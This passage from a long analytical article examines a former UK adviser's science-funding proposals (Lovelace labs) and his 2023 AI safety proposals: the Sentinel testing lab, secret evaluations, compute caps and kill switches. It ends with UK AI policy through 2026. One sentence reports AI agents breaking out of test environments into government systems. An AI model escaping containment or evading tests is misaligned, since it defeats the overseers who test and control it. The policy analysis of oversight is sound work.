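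Phillips later told Statecraft that the UK's share drops from 13% to about 3–5% if one counts the top 100 papers over ten years. He did not explain how this fits with the higher figures for AI and synthetic biology, which may reflect different years or a different counting method. He said that the measure "has all sorts of problems" and that the analysis was far from definitive.

The difference between nine papers and four matters a great deal when there are only 100. If Britain's underlying share were 13%, chance alone would leave it with nine or fewer about 15% of the time, but with four or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. Unusually high or low totals are more common than this calculation implies, because one strong laboratory can produce several of the papers.

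A bigger difficulty is that the 13% covers all of science, while the new figures cover only three fields. Britain might do worse in the new figures because it is weak at the very top, or because its strengths lie in other subjects, such as medicine. Separating the two explanations would require Britain's share of the top 1% in the same three fields.

When Phillips and Nightingale left out papers from DeepMind, which Google owns, the UK's share in AI fell to 1.9%, behind France at 4.9% and Germany at 4.2%. This is weak evidence of national decline, because the comparison removed Britain's best laboratory but kept those of France and Germany. It better supports Phillips's other argument, that Britain depends heavily on a few institutions that are very unlike university departments, since DeepMind alone accounted for roughly three-quarters of Britain's share.

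Kieron Flanagan, who studies science policy at the University of Manchester, called the work "highly suggestive" and thought funding more research of the usual kind might not help much. Douglas Kell, a former head of the public funder for biology, said the UK was probably still Europe's leader in synthetic biology and blamed falling budgets.

### Lovelace labs

Phillips wanted more of these unusual institutions. He told Statecraft that about 80% of British research outside business goes through universities, compared with 45 to 60% in similar countries, citing a review by the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Paul Nurse. He set out his idea for "Lovelace labs", named after the Victorian mathematician Ada Lovelace, in a 2022 vision document. A similar proposal, the University of Cambridge's *Disruptive Innovation Laboratories*, came out that November.

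The fullest version of the proposal is the Tony Blair Institute's paper of 20 November 2025, which Laura Ryan and Alvin Djajadikerta led. Phillips clearly contributed, though it is harder to say how much of the text is his. The footnotes cite his "personal experience in 10 Downing Street" for two points about ARIA, and he and Ryan discussed the labs together on Anglofuturism. The paper also quotes a message to "some of the authors" from Alan Kay, who has known Phillips since 2018.

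The paper starts from a group of laboratories that opened up new fields, including Bell Labs, Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge. They tended to have small teams, steady funding, and scientists and engineers in the same building. These are famous successes, though, and it is hard to know how many forgotten laboratories had the same features. The paper does describe one disappointment, Janelia, where Phillips did much of his doctorate. It finds that the pull of ordinary academic life has weakened the founders' vision there.

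Each Lovelace lab would have a director with a broad scientific vision, which the paper distinguishes from both a discipline and a narrow target. Fellows would get long-term, renewable support early in their careers. They would not apply for grants and would work at the bench in small teams instead of managing large ones. Larger projects inside a lab would have their own budgets. The paper warns against choosing general subjects such as "AI" or "biotechnology", where the labs would have to compete with rich rivals. On the podcast, Phillips and Ryan suggested more specific subjects, such as drugs for proteins with no fixed shape and whether single cells can learn.

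A new public body, the Lovelace Society, would oversee the network. According to the paper, UKRI lacks the legal freedoms needed for this role. ARIA has them, but it mostly gives out grants, and running permanent laboratories could overburden it. The government might not be able to keep funding an independent endowed charity without opening the funding to competition, a problem Phillips had met while planning ARIA. The paper therefore recommends a new law based on the ARIA Act. To avoid a slow start like ARIA's, it also proposes a three-year founding unit, costing £3 million, to look for directors and research topics before the law passes.

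The first stage would cost about £250 million a year, or 1.25% of public spending on research in 2025. That would pay for two or three major labs, at £50 million to £80 million each, and some smaller ones. Three major labs at the top of that range would use £240 million, leaving about £10 million for the smaller ones. By 2040 the network would take 3 to 4% of the research budget, which at 2025 levels would be £600 million to £800 million a year.

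For comparison, the LMB costs about £40 million a year and the Francis Crick Institute in London about £200 million. The paper's estimate is based almost entirely on institutes in the life sciences. The paper puts the cost of the largest AI laboratories at more than £500 million a year, so a Lovelace lab could copy DeepMind's way of working but not its scale.

The paper proposes a 15-year commitment, because good scientists will not leave secure careers for a lab that might close at the next budget. Outside experts would visit every five years to give advice and every ten to carry out a full review. This is a reasonable way to protect slow research, but it has the same weakness as ARIA's ten-year wait, because it could also keep a bad lab open for a long time.

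### Manchester or the South East

Tom Forth, who runs a data company and lives in Leeds, came to agree with much of the proposal but objected to its geographic focus. In *National purpose on AI*, he describes asking Google's Gemini model to list the people and institutions in the paper and their locations. Apart from one reference to Nottingham, he found no people or institutions in Britain outside the South East of England.

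He thinks the paper tells the story of the LMB in the same one-sided way. William Astbury, a physicist at Leeds, had used X-rays to study wool and worked out much about the structure of proteins. In 1938 his student Florence Bell published the first X-ray patterns of DNA. In 1945 Astbury asked the Medical Research Council to make his laboratory the national centre for molecular biology. By Forth's count, seven of the ten members of the council's board lived in London, and nine had studied at Oxford, Cambridge or London universities. The board turned Astbury down and funded Max Perutz in Cambridge, whose unit became the LMB.

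The story illustrates Forth's main worry, that committees tend to find excellence among people they already know. It does not show that the council chose badly, since the LMB was a huge success and nobody can know what Leeds would have done with the money. Forth wants one or two large labs, far from the existing scientific establishment, and thinks Manchester is the only city that fully fits. He would support the £3 million founding unit only if it were based there.

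Ryan replied on Anglofuturism that scientific excellence must decide the location. She mentioned Lee Cronin's automated chemistry laboratory in Glasgow and work in Liverpool as strengths outside the South East. Her answer leaves open who would judge excellence, which is the point of Forth's story about Astbury. The paper itself warns against hiring people for their prestige, which gives him some support.

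### Since the proposal

The paper asked the government to fund lasting laboratories in the 2026 Spending Review and proposed that the Lovelace Society report to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) described this as a merger with the business department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for science went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

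The Lovelace Society could report to the new department instead, and the law behind ARIA needs no change because it refers only to "the Secretary of State". Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) reported that a former ministerial adviser thought DSIT's closure showed that the government wanted a "fresh start" on science funding. That could help a proposal for a new kind of laboratory. But the new department's job is to connect research with business and growth, while the Lovelace paper proposes protecting scientists from commercial pressure.

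Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, has also set up a "No.10 North" to promote growth across the country. Forth suspected that insisting on Manchester would doom the labs, but under this government it might improve their chances. It is unclear whether ministers will take up the idea.

By 2023 Phillips was an honorary senior research fellow in University College London's department of science, technology, engineering and public policy, according to the Research on Research Institute's biography for a talk that year. There is no clear public record of him holding a post in 2026. In late 2025 he told Anglofuturism that he would spend January investigating whether Zen meditation can affect healing through the links between brain and body. He pointed to recordings by the neuroscientist Virginia Rutten, who engineered zebrafish so that their cells light up when active and saw waves of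 activity passing through the whole body. Phillips wonders whether some unexplained illnesses involve a fault in such waves, though this is only a hypothesis so far.

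## Warnings and proposals on AI, 2023 to 2026

In *Mind games* (Phillips, 2023), a *Spectator* article of 28 October 2023, Phillips wrote that while he was working on Covid and ARIA in Downing Street, his team often spoke with researchers who were building AI and grew increasingly worried by what they heard. Researchers at technology companies believed they were much closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, than anyone was admitting in public. Some were frightened. They did not know how to control their systems, which were doing things they could not understand or predict.

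He names no researcher or company, so nobody else can check his account of these conversations. They must have taken place before he left in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His account is plausible because by May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

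Phillips wanted elected governments to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, and he thought Britain could lead this effort. Both ideas appear in the title of his 2023 paper, *Securing Liberal Democratic Control of AGI through UK Leadership*. He made detailed proposals in the *Spectator* and in a Blair-Hague report on AI published in June 2023.

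### Checking his evidence

The *Spectator* article said that an AI had taken a few hours to rediscover banned chemical weapons "from scratch" and invent 40,000 more candidate toxins. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, did run this experiment, and described it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Their software normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on chemical weapons, they made it reward predicted toxicity instead, and in under six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and other known weapons that had not been in the training data.

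Phillips has the speed and the number right, but the total of 40,000 included the known weapons. All of them were structures on a computer that the software predicted would be toxic, and the researchers did not make or test any. The program was a specialised chemistry tool that people had deliberately used to search for poisons, so the experiment is good evidence that AI can be misused but provides little evidence about whether a superintelligence would escape control.

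He also overstated what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate in July 2023. Phillips wrote that language models could "already help with key steps" towards biological weapons capable of civilisation-scale harm. Amodei said that existing models could fill in some steps, but only incompletely and unreliably, and his main warning was about models two or three years away.

Phillips said that the chief executives of all the major laboratories had signed the extinction statement, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had not. The statement asked governments to treat the risk as a priority but did not estimate how likely it was. Phillips added that the companies' predictions about AI had usually been right so far, but he gave no examples. None of this undermines his basic point that people building the technology were openly worried about it, though the evidence for the dangers was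 less settled than his article suggests.

### Sentinel

The Tony Blair Institute published *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain* on 13 June 2023. Its four listed authors are Benedict Macon-Cooney, Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth. The note under the *Spectator* article calls Phillips a lead author.

The four argued that the government's advisers had missed the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and the models themselves until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They said that most people who understood the most advanced systems worked for private companies, which had a strong competitive reason to put safety second. The state could not regulate technology it did not understand and could not predict, so they argued that it needed sovereign AI capability, the ability to build, run or understand advanced AI without depending wholly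 on foreign companies.

Their main proposal was a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. Its staff would find ways to look inside advanced systems, test them for danger and contain them. They would keep some tests secret so that future models could not learn to pass them. They would also judge whether superintelligence was likely within two years and help countries coordinate a slowdown. Because companies were concentrating on large language models, Sentinel would look for other kinds of algorithm that were easier to interpret and control.

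Phillips and his co-authors wanted Sentinel to both do research and advise on regulation. They thought anyone writing the rules would need to keep running experiments, because developers were still discovering what their existing models could do. Under their plan, Sentinel would within five years become the "brain" of an international regulator comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Companies could share their code voluntarily at first. If enough countries agreed, the law could later require them to share it, and governments could require Sentinel's tests before buying powerful models.

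Sentinel would resemble ARIA in many ways, with similar legal freedoms, a technical expert in charge and protection from ordinary Whitehall procedures. The report also recommended that the head of the government's new AI taskforce answer directly to the prime minister, and that the taskforce spend time looking for problems before it was given a precise mission.

### Cost and feasibility

The report's chapter on Sentinel does not give a price, but for comparison it cites DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year. It puts the government's total spending on AI at £200 million to £300 million a year, so a laboratory the size of DeepMind would have cost three to five times as much. The chapter also warns that funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter.

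The report proposed new money for AI and science on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway. According to Verdict, Hague defended this by saying that people might later question spending £100 billion on a railway and £1 billion on a supercomputer for AI. That is a fair point about priorities, but it does not show that a government could spend that much on AI well.

An investor on the panel that launched the report agreed that Britain was buying too little computing power. But he said in Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* that nobody had shown how existing systems could lead to a "God-like AI" bent on destruction, and that people demanding new policy should be able to describe the risk. He also suspected that large companies favoured licences for AI models because they would hold back open-source competitors. He preferred to let existing regulators deal with specific harms.

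His objection about the missing pathway was strong in 2023, but it is weaker now that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, have broken out of test environments and entered government systems. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, records these incidents. The incidents give regulators a specific failure to prevent, though they do not show that AI could cause extinction. The Blair-Hague report had suggested that highly capable agents might prove too dangerous to allow at all.

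One of the report's smaller proposals was that AI companies should label the synthetic images they produce. In *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain*, Tim Smith (2023) asked Blair how this could work when people can edit out watermarks. Blair replied that he did not yet know but expected strong penalties for offenders.

Sentinel's independence was also a problem. Phillips and his co-authors wanted government to take more advice from technology companies and to bring in their staff for a year at a time, under a code of conduct that was "not onerous". In the *Spectator*, Phillips warned that companies might end up writing their own tests and rules. A public laboratory needs people who have built advanced systems, but those who expect to return to their old employers may be reluctant to judge those companies harshly.

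### The Alan Turing Institute and public computing

Sentinel was to take over funding from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The report said that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge". A lack of money could not fully explain this, because EleutherAI, an open-source research group, and Mila, a public institute in Montreal, had made progress on fairly low budgets. The report proposed closing only the institute's AI work and letting it concentrate on digital twins, which are computer models of real objects and systems.

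Sir Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, told Times Higher Education that the criticism was "ill-informed" and that the Tony Blair Institute had not consulted widely. He pointed to the Turing's work with industry and the public sector and its ability to bring experts together. This work is useful, but it does not answer the complaint that the Turing had played little part in the main advances. However, the government founded the Turing in 2015 for data science and added AI only two years later, so part of the criticism was for failing at a job it had not been designed to do.

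No government closed the Turing's AI work. According to *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D*, an opinion piece on the party blog Lib Dem Voice, the institute was later pushed towards defence research, which caused unrest among its staff. In June 2026 ministers still counted the Turing among the leaders of British AI research.

In the report, Phillips and his co-authors also argued that the government planned to buy too little computing power. It intended to buy 3,000 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, for a national research resource. They estimated that this was a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train one model. They asked for 30,000, and for an exascale supercomputer, which performs a billion billion calculations a second, within a year instead of by 2026. They also proposed that researchers who wanted a large share of the public computing power should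 have to show that they would use it responsibly.

Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, came fully into service in 2025 with about 5,400 accelerators. That was more than originally planned but far fewer than the report called for, although each newer chip does more work. Labour shelved the exascale project in August 2024 and revived it in June 2025.

### Slowing the race

The June report proposed that Britain regulate relatively lightly, stay close to American standards at first and rely on an expert regulator. Four months later, writing alone in the *Spectator*, Phillips put much more emphasis on limiting what companies could do.

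Phillips described AI companies as being in a race that none could safely leave. Their leaders knew the risks, but each feared that their company would become irrelevant if it slowed down while the others carried on. He therefore thought that further warnings would achieve little, and that something outside the companies had to change what all of them could do at once.

He thought the companies' own evaluations, or "evals", could not do this, because the companies chose the testers and tested a model only once it existed. By then they had spent the money and had a strong incentive to release it. This was mostly true at the time, but Anthropic had promised the month before to test its models during training, each time the effective computing power used to train them grew fourfold.

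Phillips wanted an independent body to audit the risks of each new generation of AI before its release. Such an audit could stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, but it would usually happen after training, so it has some of the same weakness as the evaluations he criticised. It would not stop thieves from stealing the model or the company from using it internally. Several of his other ideas apply earlier.

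One of them appears in the June report, which recommended that companies report training runs above a threshold, such as the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Cloud providers would also check the identity of customers who bought very large amounts of computing power, as banks check theirs. Governments would then know about powerful systems before they were finished. The idea is workable, since the European Union later put a similar rule into its AI Act, which requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

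In the *Spectator* Phillips went further and suggested a cap on the computing power used in training. According to the June report, that computing power was doubling about every six months, which would multiply it by 64 in three years. If better algorithms also halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, companies without a cap could after three years train systems with the equivalent of 512 times as much computing power (64 × 8). With a cap at today's level, they would still gain a factor of eight from the algorithms. A cap could therefore slow progress a great deal without stopping it, and regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady.

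He also mentioned the idea of an international laboratory through which governments would control the development of AI. This is more ambitious than Sentinel, which was meant mainly to test and understand what companies built. A shared laboratory could end the race between its members, but only if they also stopped companies from continuing the race outside it. Phillips admitted that technology companies would dislike the expense.

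His last proposal was physical security around advanced models, including "kill switches" in case a system seemed to pose a problem. Such a switch works only on machines the operator can reach, so it would be useful in a data centre where a new model was still being tested, but not against copies that had already spread to other computers. Britain has a further difficulty because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

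### What Britain had done by December 2026

The AI Security Institute, which grew out of the 2023 taskforce, is the closest thing Britain has to Sentinel. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, and Keir Starmer "poured resources" into it, according to The Spectator. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced Burnham's July 2026 transfer of responsibility for it to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

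This brings the institute closer to the prime minister, as the Blair-Hague report recommended for its predecessor. The same announcement created another AI Taskforce, again modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. Patrick Vallance, who had worked with Phillips on testing and ARIA, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. But the taskforce's job is to promote growth and the use of AI in public services, so Vallance's access to Burnham does not by itself give safety researchers more power.

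The larger difference from Sentinel is in legal powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute in November 2026 but noted that it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. Companies do not have to let it test a model before release, tell it about incidents or act on its findings. The committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for the most advanced AI and identified ten gaps. These include independent checks of companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, controls on training and internal use, and the power to halt a model. Phillips had asked for something similar in each of these areas three years earlier.

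Britain has also started to fund its own AI research. In June 2026 the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable* announced two laboratories, SOFAIR at University College London and BOLD at Oxford. SOFAIR will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and BOLD will look for more efficient ways for machines to learn. This partly fits the 2023 call for alternatives to the companies' approach, although the announcement emphasises low cost and ease of use more than control. The laboratories share up to £60 million over six years, or about £10 million a year, which is roughly 1% of the DeepMind budget that the 2023 report used for comparison. Both are at universities, which Phillips thinks already do too much of British research.

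Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests using the government's Sovereign AI Fund to back open-source developers in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth, who could build what no single country could afford. It recommends that Britain aim for enough computing power to run critical services rather than try to match the United States or China. The case for some independence grew stronger in 2026, when the United States temporarily limited access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2023 Phillips had worried mainly about the power of the companies, but these limits were imposed by a friendly government.

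Binding law has moved more slowly. Labour promised in 2024 to fill the gap in AI regulation but had not done so a year later, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced systems. In September 2026 peers asked for emergency powers such as an AI kill switch, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

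On 19 October ministers proposed an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules would follow after consultation. Elle Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause went much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. It could cover a developer if, for example, a British energy company used its model. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

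Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the bill could carry some further requirements but did not fully deal with AI. He wanted international principles before a separate AI law and gave no date for that law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, covering human oversight, incident reporting, independent testing and beneficial uses of AI. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since said that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

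Reynolds's worry is the most serious practical objection to acting alone. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. The EU has an AI law and Britain does not, so the four-point difference is a rough estimate of how many more releases such a law might delay or block, though other European rules could also explain it. Even a brief loss of access could matter if the missing model was the best one for finding security flaws.

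Phillips and his co-authors had partly anticipated this. They thought bans on dangerous abilities had to be international, but advised Britain to start Sentinel at once and invite other countries to join later. Britain has followed that advice on testing, but is still waiting for other countries on binding rules.

### His influence on policy

The Tony Blair Institute's claim that its reports helped inform the creation of the AI Security Institute is hard to test. Its June 2023 AI report came out too late to have prompted the taskforce, which the government launched in April, or the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, which Rishi Sunak had already announced. The earlier Blair-Hague report, from February, could have influenced either decision, and the June report could have affected what the taskforce became.

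On 18 June, five days after the AI report, the government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as head of the taskforce, with a direct line to the prime minister. This matched one of the report's main recommendations, but ministers had probably been planning it already, since five days is a short time to choose a chair and agree the terms.

Sunak was also hearing from other people, including Demis Hassabis, who briefed him in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence, according to the New Statesman (2026). Phillips had left Downing Street seven months before the taskforce began. Published sources show that he helped write advice that the government partly followed, but not that ministers acted because of him.
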